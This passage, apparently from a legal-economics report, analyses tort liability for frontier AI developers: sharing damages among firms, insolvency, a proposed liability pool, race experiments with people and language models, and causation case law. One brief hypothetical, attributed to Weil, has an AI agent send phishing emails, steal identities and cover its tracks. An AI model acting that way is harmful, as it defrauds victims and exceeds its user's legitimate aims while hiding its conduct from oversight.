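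Joint and several liability does not prevent the dilution of incentives among solvent firms. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, explain that a firm that pays the victim in full can usually sue the others for their shares, so the loss ends up divided much as it would be under proportionate liability. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, concluded that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. In their standard example, two firms dump waste in one landfill, and each extra load does more damage than the last. Under strict liability, a firm that dumps more also raises the other firm's bill but ignores that part of the cost. Charging each firm for all the damage its own waste adds would fix this, but the total payments would exceed the victim's loss.

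Unequal shares of liability can help or hurt. Courts often assign a larger share to the more careless firm, though some have divided damages by sales or contributed risk instead. When shares depend on carelessness, taking care both reduces the expected harm and shifts some of the liability to other firms. Guttel and Leshem consider two manufacturers whose components must both fail before a customer suffers a loss of 90. Care costs 16 and halves a component's chance of being defective, from two-thirds to one-third. If one manufacturer takes care, the expected harm falls from 40 to 20, which justifies the cost. But even if the court then assigned the careful manufacturer only a third of the blame, its expected liability would fall from 20 to about 7. That saving of 13 is less than the cost of care, so neither manufacturer takes it.

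When precautions are complements, meaning that each is worth more if the others are in place, firms may instead take too much care as they compete for a smaller share of the blame. Misuse of AI could fit this description because of the substitution argument. If an attacker refused by one developer can turn to an equally capable rival model, a safeguard achieves little until the rivals adopt it too. Under strict liability with equal shares, the first firm to take care gains almost nothing, but if shares depend on carelessness, that firm pays a smaller part of the damages and its rivals pay more.

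### Excusing the careful firm

Suppose instead that courts apply negligence and accept the $500 million precaution as reasonable care. A firm that buys it owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the purchase removes all of the firm's expected liability rather than a tenth of it. The table shows what the firm saves, before subtracting the cost of the precaution, if careless firms owe damages for the whole loss.

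| Rule | Firm able to pay $1 trillion | Firm with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, five equal shares | $200 million | $100 million |
| Strict liability, this firm pays everything | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Negligence, all five careless and sharing equally | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Negligence, only this firm careless | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Under negligence, the firm buys the precaution in every case. If A is the most the firm could be made to pay, and the precaution lowers the probability of the loss from p₀ to p₁, buying it cuts the firm's expected liability by (p₀ − p₁) × A under strict liability and by p₀ × A under negligence. For the precaution to be worthwhile, A would have to be at least $500 billion under strict liability but only $50 billion under negligence.

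Landes and Posner had a more general result, which Golding restates and proves in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (1982). If courts set the standard of care at the efficient level and firms can pay the damages, every firm meets the standard, however the court would have divided the damages. Guttel and Leshem illustrate why with two injurers who can each spend 20 to prevent a harm of 100. If both are careless, one owes 90% of the damages and the other 10%. The first takes care because 20 is less than 90. The second would then owe the full 100 if it were careless, so it takes care too.

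Golding's proof works by contradiction. If both firms preferred to be careless, each must expect to spend less on care and damages combined than it would cost to meet the standard. Their total costs would then be lower too, so carelessness would be cheaper for society and the standard could not have been efficient. Dillbary's bystander example is consistent with this proof, because requiring all four to spend $60 is inefficient when one rescue is enough. The usual remedy is to put the duty on one of them, and Dillbary notes that choosing the tallest could work.

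The result also depends on who pays the share of a firm that took care. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on their earlier work, describes a model in which a careless firm pays only for the extra damage that care would have prevented. Under joint liability it pays for all of that extra damage, and the outcome is efficient. Under proportionate liability it pays its own share, and the victim cannot recover the share assigned to the careful firm, which owes nothing. In the five-firm example, the extra damage averages a tenth of the loss. The precaution would be worth $1 billion to a firm liable for all of that tenth and $200 million to a firm liable for a fifth of it. The firm would therefore buy the precaution under joint liability but not under proportionate liability.

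Causation is a more basic problem. The precaution would have prevented only one in ten of these disasters, so a victim who must show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one will lose. Unless courts relax that burden, taking the precaution does not reduce a firm's expected liability under negligence. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, argue for setting damages at the harm multiplied by the probability that negligence caused it. They call this proportional liability, though it does not divide the loss among firms. Here those damages would be $100 billion, which the smaller firm has just enough assets to pay. Its expected liability for being careless would be $1 billion, so it would take the precaution.

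Courts must also be able to recognise good care. Golding finds that when courts and firms are equally uncertain, there is usually some standard that produces efficient care under any sharing rule. When firms know more than courts, the sharing rule matters, and letting a firm that has paid damages recover part of them from the others can work better than letting it recover nothing. Frontier AI is closer to the case where firms know more.

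A large prize can still outweigh the incentive to take a precaution. If the precaution lowers a firm's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by one percentage point, as assumed earlier, its total cost rises to $1.5 billion. A fully solvent firm liable for the whole loss under strict liability would no longer take it. Under negligence that firm still would, because it saves at least $2 billion, but the firm with $100 billion in assets would not.

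### When firms cannot pay

Ramakrishnan defends negligence with a starker example. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage if the developer chose the safer way and $5 trillion if it chose the more profitable way. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers could argue internally for better testing as protection against insolvency. This is an argument against proposals such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly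 liable for catastrophes.

He thinks that even a modest increase in the odds of escaping liability would be a significant incentive, but that depends on the cost of the precaution. In the five-firm example, the firm with $100 billion buys the precaution only if it expects at least a 44% chance that the court will excuse the firm. It would also refuse any precaution that cost more than the $1 billion it expects to lose by being careless, as with the comprehensive regime in the first table of safety regimes.

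Insolvency also changes the comparison between joint and proportionate liability. If four of the five firms are bankrupt and the fifth can pay $1 trillion, joint liability removes the dilution by making the fifth firm pay its rivals' shares as well as its own. Under strict liability, the precaution then saves that firm $1 billion, so the firm buys it. Under proportionate liability, the precaution still saves the firm only $200 million.

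But joint liability can also make a solvent firm behave like an insolvent one, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose two firms face a 1% chance of jointly causing a $200 billion loss. One has no assets and the other has $100 billion. For $400 million, the second firm could limit the loss to $100 billion, perhaps with monitoring that catches an attack early. Under joint and strict liability, it would lose its full $100 billion with or without the monitoring, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Under proportionate liability, the monitoring would cut its half of the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion. At a 1% chance, that saves an average of $500 million, which is more than the monitoring costs, so the firm buys it.

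If the second firm had $200 billion in assets, monitoring would save it $1 billion under joint liability and $500 million under proportionate liability. It would buy the monitoring under either rule, but if the monitoring cost $600 million, it would do so only under joint liability. So neither rule is always better, as Kornhauser and Revesz also conclude.

The domino effect arises only when a precaution makes the disaster smaller. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, point out that in Kornhauser and Revesz's model the harm is certain and firms control only its size. In the five-firm example, the precaution changes the probability of a fixed loss, so joint liability always gives a strictly liable firm at least as much reason to be careful as proportionate liability does. The case for joint liability is therefore stronger for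 measures that prevent a catastrophe than for those that limit its damage.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes extending joint liability, which normally applies to firms that helped cause the harm, to frontier AI developers that had no part in it. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on US state insurance guaranty associations, which use money collected from surviving insurers to pay a failed insurer's policyholders, up to a limit.

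Each developer's share would depend on its risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on the developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses formulas to charge banks for deposit insurance. Because every developer would be exposed to its rivals' failures, he expects them to watch one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, as many large American law firms have done. The mutual could charge riskier members more and offer fuller coverage only to those that meet higher safety standards.

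In the five-firm example, if the firm with $100 billion causes the $1 trillion loss, the other four owe the remaining $900 billion, or $225 billion each. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves that firm $100 million, so its own incentive does not change. But the precaution also saves each rival $225 million, or $900 million in total. No rival would pay $500 million for it alone, because each gets only a quarter of that total. The scheme therefore dilutes the incentives of the firms that are supposed to monitor, rather than those of the firm that caused the harm. If each rival put in $125 million, all four would gain, so the scheme works only if they can act together.

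The rivals must also be able to pay. If each has only $100 billion, the precaution saves the four of them $400 million in total. With the first firm's own $100 million, the saving is $500 million, exactly what the precaution costs. A pool is no more careful than a single firm with the same combined assets would be, and these five firms could cover only half the loss.

A negligence standard would make the monitoring incentive much stronger. A firm with $30 billion has too little to lose for negligence liability alone to persuade it to take a $500 million precaution. Suppose it has four rivals with $100 billion each. If the firm stays careless, each rival has a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $1 billion. If it takes the precaution, courts would not hold it liable, and there would be no damages to share. Any one of the rivals would therefore gain by paying for the precaution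 itself. Friedman's scheme can be combined with either rule, but he accepts that it would do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

The obvious objection to the pool is that careful firms would subsidise careless ones. Friedman's main answer is that the pool should pay only after the responsible firm has used up its own assets, so the firm would lose as much as it does today. He weakens this answer by suggesting exceptions, such as for a firm close to a safety breakthrough, whose collapse might send its staff and technology to less scrupulous rivals. If the pool took over after the first $50 billion, the precaution would save the firm in the example only $50 million. To limit the damage to incentives, he would make the pool's money a loan the firm must repay and restrict the firm's access to government grants and regulatory safe harbours. He also argues that the public already bears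 the cost of this recklessness, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object.

Scaling the shares to riskiness is also meant to help, but the proposed inputs mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share, and one that won customers by being safer would owe more. Unless the formula included evidence of precautions, careful firms would still pay for harm caused by careless ones.

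Trout says market-based alternatives to insurance, including Friedman's, seem to be "trying to reinvent the wheel". He favours compulsory insurance, ideally from a single specialised mutual. The main practical difference is that a mutual can raise a careless member's premium before anything goes wrong, whereas a guaranty scheme bills the surviving firms afterwards. But insurance also protects the firm that causes the disaster, which weakens its incentive to prevent it, so Trout's plan depends on the insurer monitoring its members well. Friedman's plan could work alongside such insurance, with the pool covering losses above the policy limit.

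Both plans would have competitors discussing their unreleased products, which raises the risk of collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes political, economic and legal barriers to promoting safe AI. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust's "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would still add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An agreement to delay releases is harder to judge. It may be the most useful thing a pool could do in a race, but it also keeps better products off the market, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether the firms meant to improve safety or to limit competition.

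New firms would have particular reason to worry, because a start-up with $5 billion in assets and a 1% share of the $900 billion shortfall would owe $9 billion for a disaster it had nothing to do with. Lenders might therefore avoid it. Jacob and Lovat describe a similar reaction in the 1980s, when the growing use of strict liability together with joint liability led American insurers to exclude environmental damage and banks to lend less to hazardous industries. Established firms would not want a poorly funded newcomer whose debts they might inherit, and could set safety standards that keep it out. Friedman's article does not address this problem. A cap on each member's contribution, tied to its assets, would protect newcomers but leave more of the loss with the victims.

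The proposal also doesn't deal with developers outside the pool. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman's shorter version of the proposal, leaves the definition of membership to a longer paper. A foreign laboratory that never joined would owe nothing when a member failed, and members would have little influence over its behavior. It could also gain from any delay the members agreed on, like the unreachable firm in the extension of Tan's model. Governments could make membership a condition of selling AI services in their countries, which would bring in foreign companies that want those customers but not developers with nothing to sell there.

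## Experiments with racing players and mock jurors

The calculations so far assume that firms compare the penalty with the prize and act on the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, is one of the few attempts to check how people behave in such a race. They paired strangers online and asked them to play rival companies.

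### A race with a private penalty

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

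Only winners, including tied ones, could suffer a "setback", which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time under the 60% cap faced a 30% risk. The table gives the points a player could expect from a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

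| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the 10% cap, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the penalty hardly matters. Under the higher caps, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones, and constant recklessness is a poor strategy even against a careful rival. But a single Unsafe move against a careful rival still wins the whole prize instead of a share, at little risk, so each player is always tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

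Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected more Safe play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both (105 players in the 60% group and 138 in the 90% group). They also expected people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task to play Unsafe more often, but people's gambling choices did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

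The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing how people had behaved under the other two. Its 98 players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which differed statistically significantly from each of the other groups in a simple comparison. This evidence that penalties work is weaker than it looks, because about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the simple comparison treats partners as independent although they react to each other. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for these reactions and adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

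The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This association is weaker, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. People who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later.

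The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations isolates the effect of one move on the next.

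The rules could also explain some of the trailing players' recklessness, even if those players don't fear losing. Because a loser can't suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and collects the extra 1.4 points every round.

This is also where the game departs most from tort law, under which a developer that comes last can still be liable for hurting someone. The setback is closer to the penalty in Tan's model, which falls only on the leader. Like expected liability, though, the setback becomes more likely the more careless a player is, and a player can lose no more than they have earned in the race, much as a company can lose no more than its assets.

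But the game has no victim, so players have no moral reason to hold back and nobody to compensate. They see their exact risk on the screen, and their losses don't depend on whether a court finds causation or an insurer pays. The failed prediction shows that these players ignored a higher chance of losing a few pounds. It is weak evidence about the effect of damages many times larger than the prize, because no version of the game let anyone lose more than they had won. The researchers would like future versions to test liability, among other measures.

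### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), by a larger team that included both researchers, reported how language models played the game. The team had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play both sides of the race and compared the first five rounds with the human data.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but each model varied less than people did. When an algorithm sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's games appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

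Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the calculating firm of economic theory. It chose Unsafe almost always under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its standard setting, it predicts a similar drop, from 98% Unsafe play under the 60% cap to 2% under the 90% cap. People showed no drop between those two caps. The simulation fits their choices only at a setting where better strategies hardly tend to spread.

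Pham and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on language models as substitutes for people, although models would let researchers test dozens of liability rules cheaply. An experimenter could get nearly any result from a model by choosing the prompt. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitude to risk made no difference.

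The team also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In another test, changing the game's cover story shifted how often the model chose Unsafe by as much as 34 percentage points when the letter P stood for Safe, but had no effect when Q stood for Safe. The team did not give the seven main models the comprehension test, so their apparent strategies may also be the result of miscounting.

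Races with more players did not clearly show whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, as many of the theoretical models predict they do. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures could not isolate the effect of competition.

### Sharing the bill in the laboratory

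Older experiments leave out the race but include an actual duty to pay damages. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, tested whether diluted liability changes what people do. In each group of five, one person was a potential victim and the other four each chose between a harmless activity and a more profitable harmful one. A single harmful choice wiped out the victim's earnings, and further ones did no extra damage. Everyone who chose the harmful activity split the cost of compensating the victim.

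Their example shows how a factory's incentive to pollute depends on how many others do. A factory earns $24 from a harmless activity and $35 from a polluting one, which costs the victim $24. A factory that pollutes alone keeps $11 after paying damages. Two polluters split the same $24 in damages and keep $23 each, still less than they would earn from the harmless activity, but three keep $27 each.

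Participants stated what they would do for each possible number of others joining in. When the instructions did not mention pollution, very few would choose the harmful activity alone or with one other person, but 92% would with two others and 96% with three. Most also chose it when they had to decide without knowing what the others would do.

This is some of the best evidence that people respond to diluted liability. Dillbary and colleagues also conclude that group liability can encourage wrongdoing, but they designed the game so that the harm stayed the same however many factories polluted. Three factories that polluted and paid for the harm ended with $81 in total, compared with $72 if none polluted, so polluting also benefited the group. Careless AI developers are more likely to add to one another's risk, in which case each would pay a smaller share of a larger total.

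More surprisingly, fewer people were willing to choose the harmful activity when two or three others did in a version without liability, even though it was always more profitable there. The researchers suggest that compensating the victim eased people's consciences, and participants did rate the harmful activity as fairer when more of them shared the payment. If executives react the same way, a duty to pay could weaken any moral reluctance they feel about joining a race. The experiment also casts some doubt on the excuse that the others would have gone ahead anyway, because many participants would act only if at least two others did, so each one's willingness helped lead the others to act.

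*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) compared joint and proportionate liability. In Strasbourg, 240 students played in pairs for 20 rounds. Each player chose how much to spend on safety, from 0 to 23, to reduce a harm that was certain to happen. Each owed half of the remaining damage and, under joint liability, any part of the other player's share left unpaid. The best outcome for society required both players to choose 13. The table compares the average choices with what theory predicts.

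| Assets (richer and poorer player) | Rule | Richer: predicted | Richer: actual | Poorer: predicted | Poorer: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint | 19.6 | 15.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 120 and 20 | Proportionate | 16.1 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 120 and 55 | Joint | 10.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| 120 and 55 | Proportionate | 10.7 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| 80 and 20 | Joint | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 80 and 20 | Proportionate | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

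Players who could not pay for the harm mostly stopped trying to reduce it, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts, but they learned to do this over repeated rounds. In the pairs with assets of 80 and 20 under joint liability, the richer player spent an average of 8.4 on reducing harm in the first round and 0.1 in the last. Garcia and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, with only one potential injurer, in which insolvency made no difference, so the effect may depend on the set-up.

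Theory predicts that joint liability will work better when only one player can pay. In the experiment, however, proportionate liability was better for society in pairs with an insolvent member, and joint liability was better when both could pay. Richer players with an insolvent partner spent about the same on average under either rule, but their spending varied about twice as much under joint liability. This variation may explain why joint liability did worse in those pairs, since in this game spending far below the average adds more harm than spending equally far above it prevents.

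This result does not settle whether joint liability would work for AI catastrophes. Only 40 students played under each combination of rule and assets, and their spending reduced the size of a harm that was certain to happen. The economic case for joint liability is stronger when spending makes a disaster less likely.

### Jurors and the liability cliff

These players all knew exactly what they would owe, but a developer facing a lawsuit has to guess how a jury will divide the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American adults two stories each about accidents involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system itself.

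In at least one of their two stories, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system. The law doesn't allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay. After learning that, the participants divided the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. If a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer answers for an employee, all of the AI's share should have moved to the company. But in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of it went to the victim or the user. Under a less demanding standard, which divides the AI's share in proportion to the others' original shares, only 27% of those verdicts gave the victim or the user too much.

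One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a loss of $100,000, the company would owe $30,000 under proportionate liability, instead of the $55,000 it would owe if it had kept its original 40% and taken on the AI's 15%. Under joint liability, it would owe up to $75,000 if the user had no money. A joint rule therefore protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

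Nguyen and colleagues then looked at what they call liability cliffs, where a small change in the percentage of fault causes a large jump in what someone pays. Under joint liability, a company that owes nothing at 0% of the fault can owe almost everything at 1%. Some American states put this cliff at 51% instead. Victims face similar cliffs, and under the strictest rule they recover nothing if they bear even 1% of the fault. A sympathetic juror who knows the rule could adjust the percentages to get the victim paid.

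Few participants crossed a cliff when they divided the fault a third time, with an on-screen calculator showing who would pay what. Among those who had learned about a cliff, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those whose rules had none. None of the participants who crossed mentioned the money when explaining why. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming it had assured the user the data would be safe, a detail that was not in the story. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

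The researchers use these findings to argue for joint and several liability among companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Users usually have less money than AI companies, so victims recover less when jurors shift blame to users. Jurors also seem unlikely to blame a faultless company just because it is wealthy.

The argument about victims is convincing within its limits, but the evidence on jurors is less convincing. Joint liability raised the share of verdicts that put some fault on the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. The survey reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged them from changing their minds. It also didn't tell them who could afford to pay, whereas real jurors can guess that an AI company is richer than its customer. Unlike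 these participants, real jurors also hear from lawyers and argue with one another.

None of the stories put two AI developers on trial together, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between rivals. One story comes close to the substitution argument, though. A fan makes several identical recordings that imitate an influencer begging for help, one with an AI tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. A scammer uses one of them to extract a false ransom from the influencer's husband, and nobody knows which. In one set of 52 verdicts, 44 assigned no fault to the AI company. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants had read in the survey that there was no evidence the AI's recording was the one played, and had been taught to apply the but-for test.

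### From players to companies

None of these experiments combines a race with a liability rule, though doing so would not be hard. The race game could include a bystander who loses money when Unsafe development fails, and the player who caused the failure would have to pay, even if that player came last. Researchers could then vary the damages, the chance that the bystander proves the case, and each player's assets. They could also exempt one player in each pair from liability to test the extension of Tan's model, which predicts that a rival beyond the court's reach wins the race but waits almost as long before deploying.

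Even that experiment would test individuals playing for small sums. Companies have lawyers and finance staff to calculate expected damages, so they may respond to changes that an online player would overlook. The Strasbourg students needed practice to discover that liability beyond their assets didn't matter to them, but a nearly insolvent developer could work that out before its first accident. The similar responses to the 60% and 90% caps are therefore weak evidence that companies would ignore a larger penalty.

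The tendency to copy a rival's last move may carry over better to executives, because it does not depend on arithmetic mistakes. Executives also watch what competitors release, and they have far more to lose by coming second than players in an experiment do. But the finding is exploratory, and repeating it with company managers would make it more persuasive. No laboratory can offer a prize worth billions of dollars, so experiments cannot show how large a judgment would have to be to slow a frontier developer.

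## Court decisions on harm that someone else would have caused anyway

The size of a judgment matters only if a developer expects to lose in court. An obvious defence for a developer in a race is that a rival would have caused the harm anyway. The developer could argue that a rival's model would have done similar harm later, that another cause was already enough to produce the same harm, or that its own carelessness made no difference because a carefully tested model would have failed in the same way. Defendants often win with the last argument. The first two rarely succeed, though they sometimes reduce the damages.

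The usual starting point for American law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors called the American Law Institute. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 26 contains the ordinary but-for test.

### A similar harm, later

Suppose an AI agent destroys a hospital's records in March, and a rival would have released an equally dangerous agent in June. The but-for test applies to the hospital's specific loss in March, not to losses of that general kind. Without the first agent's release, the hospital would still have had its records that month, so the release caused the loss. By the same reasoning, a killer causes a death even though the victim would have died eventually.

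The June release could still affect the amount of damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a New Hampshire case from 1932, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died from the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company had deprived him of only a moment of life, and if it would have crippled him, the damages should reflect what he could have earned in that condition. A developer could argue that it deprived the hospital of only three months' use of its records. But the boy was already falling when he grabbed the wire, while the developer would have to show that the rival's agent would have reached this hospital and destroyed the same records, and it cannot prove that with a release schedule.

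English courts have also been reluctant to let one wrongdoer benefit from another's wrongdoing. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a driver injured a man's leg, a robber later shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The House of Lords held that the driver still owed damages for the original injury. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), a natural disease later disabled an injured worker, and the Lords stopped the damages at that point. A rival's careless release is more like the shooting than the disease, and a release that never hurt the victim should help the defendant even less.

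The argument is stronger if the rival's model is already on the market and a criminal can choose between them. Ramakrishnan describes the but-for question in a cyberattack case as whether the model enabled an attack that the wrongdoer "would not otherwise have conducted". A developer could admit that the attacker used its model and argue that she would otherwise have used a competitor's. A literal reading of the but-for test would excuse the developer. It would also excuse the competitor if the attacker had used the competitor's model instead, so neither developer would be liable.

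Under the standard legal approach, a cause that was ready but never took effect doesn't count as a cause of the harm. If one person poisons a traveller's water and another shoots him before he drinks it, the shooter caused the death, even though the poison would have killed him within the hour. By that reasoning, the model an attacker used was a cause and the rival model she could have used was not. But a developer only supplies a tool that someone else decides to misuse, and a court might ask what the tool added to what she already had. The point is unsettled, because American courts started hearing suits over general-purpose models only in the last few years. The argument that the tool added nothing is probably the version of the substitution argument with the best chance in court, especially if the attacker already had access to the rival model.

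### Two causes that were each enough

The classic cases on simultaneous causes involve railways and forest fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have caused the same damage alone. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), nobody knew who had started the second fire, and either fire alone would have been enough to cause the damage. The Wisconsin court made the railway pay for everything, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each avoid liability by blaming the other. It would have excused the railway if the other fire had been natural or so much larger that it engulfed the railway's.

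Section 27 of the Restatement generalizes these cases. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Unlike the Wisconsin court, the Restatement applies this rule even when the competing cause was innocent.

Its commentary extends the rule to causes that are sufficient only in combination, such as three people carelessly leaning on a car parked at the edge of a mountain when it takes two to push it over. AI agents could cause harm in a similar way. Suppose a hospital's booking system crashes if it receives more than 100 requests a second, and three developers' agents send 60 requests a second per developer. If any one developer's agents were removed, the system would still receive 120 and crash, so no developer is a but-for cause. Under the commentary, all three are causes. If a fourth developer's agents sent one request a second,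 Section 36 would protect that developer because its contribution was trivial.

A second sufficient cause therefore gives the victim another defendant to sue and does not excuse the first. It may reduce what each developer pays, depending on how the court divides the loss. But Section 27 covers only causes that would have produced the harm at the same time, so it does not cover a rival whose model was still in training. The fire cases also involved two fires that both reached the property. When only one product did the harm and nobody can tell whose it was, courts need another rule, such as dividing damages by market share.

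### Carelessness that made no difference

In *Perkins v. Texas & New Orleans Railroad* (1962), a train travelling at 37 miles an hour hit a car at a Louisiana crossing and killed a passenger. The railway's own speed limit there was 25. The state's supreme court found that the crew could not have stopped in time even at 25, and it rejected as speculation the argument that a slower train might have given the car time to clear the track. The railway won because the court did not consider its speeding a cause of the death.

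A developer that skipped weeks of testing to beat a rival could make the same defence by arguing that the tests would not have found the fault. This is why Weil thinks negligence law will often fail victims of AI. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that developers are currently liable only if they omit well-established precautions that plaintiffs "can prove would have prevented the injury". In a later article, Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Its victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have stopped it, and they may be unable to prove that any would have.

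According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that plaintiffs will struggle to connect a missing test with a harmful output because nobody can trace the chain of events through a model's inner workings. Under strict liability, they would need to show only that the model caused the injury. Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars share this worry about opacity. But Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, finds that scholars writing about AI liability have mostly avoided the question of causation.

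Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced this problem before and relaxed the proof they require. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that they would have obeyed the warning, so many courts presume they would have. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard and no sign saying so. Nobody saw what happened, and the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violations had not caused the deaths. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

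Ramakrishnan also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Even if the drug caused the disease, the correct dose might have caused it too. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the overdose was wrongful because it raised the chance of this kind of harm. When that kind of harm follows, a court may infer that the wrongful part of the conduct caused it.

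The same inference would fit some AI cases well. If a developer skipped tests of how its chatbot responds to suicidal users and such a user then killed himself, the harm would be the one the tests were meant to prevent. The inference would fail if the developer skipped biological weapons tests and the model then ran a phishing scam. In cases between these, the strength of the inference depends largely on how specific the omitted test was. A jury would have less basis for it in a general complaint that the company should have spent another month on safety than in a doubled dose.

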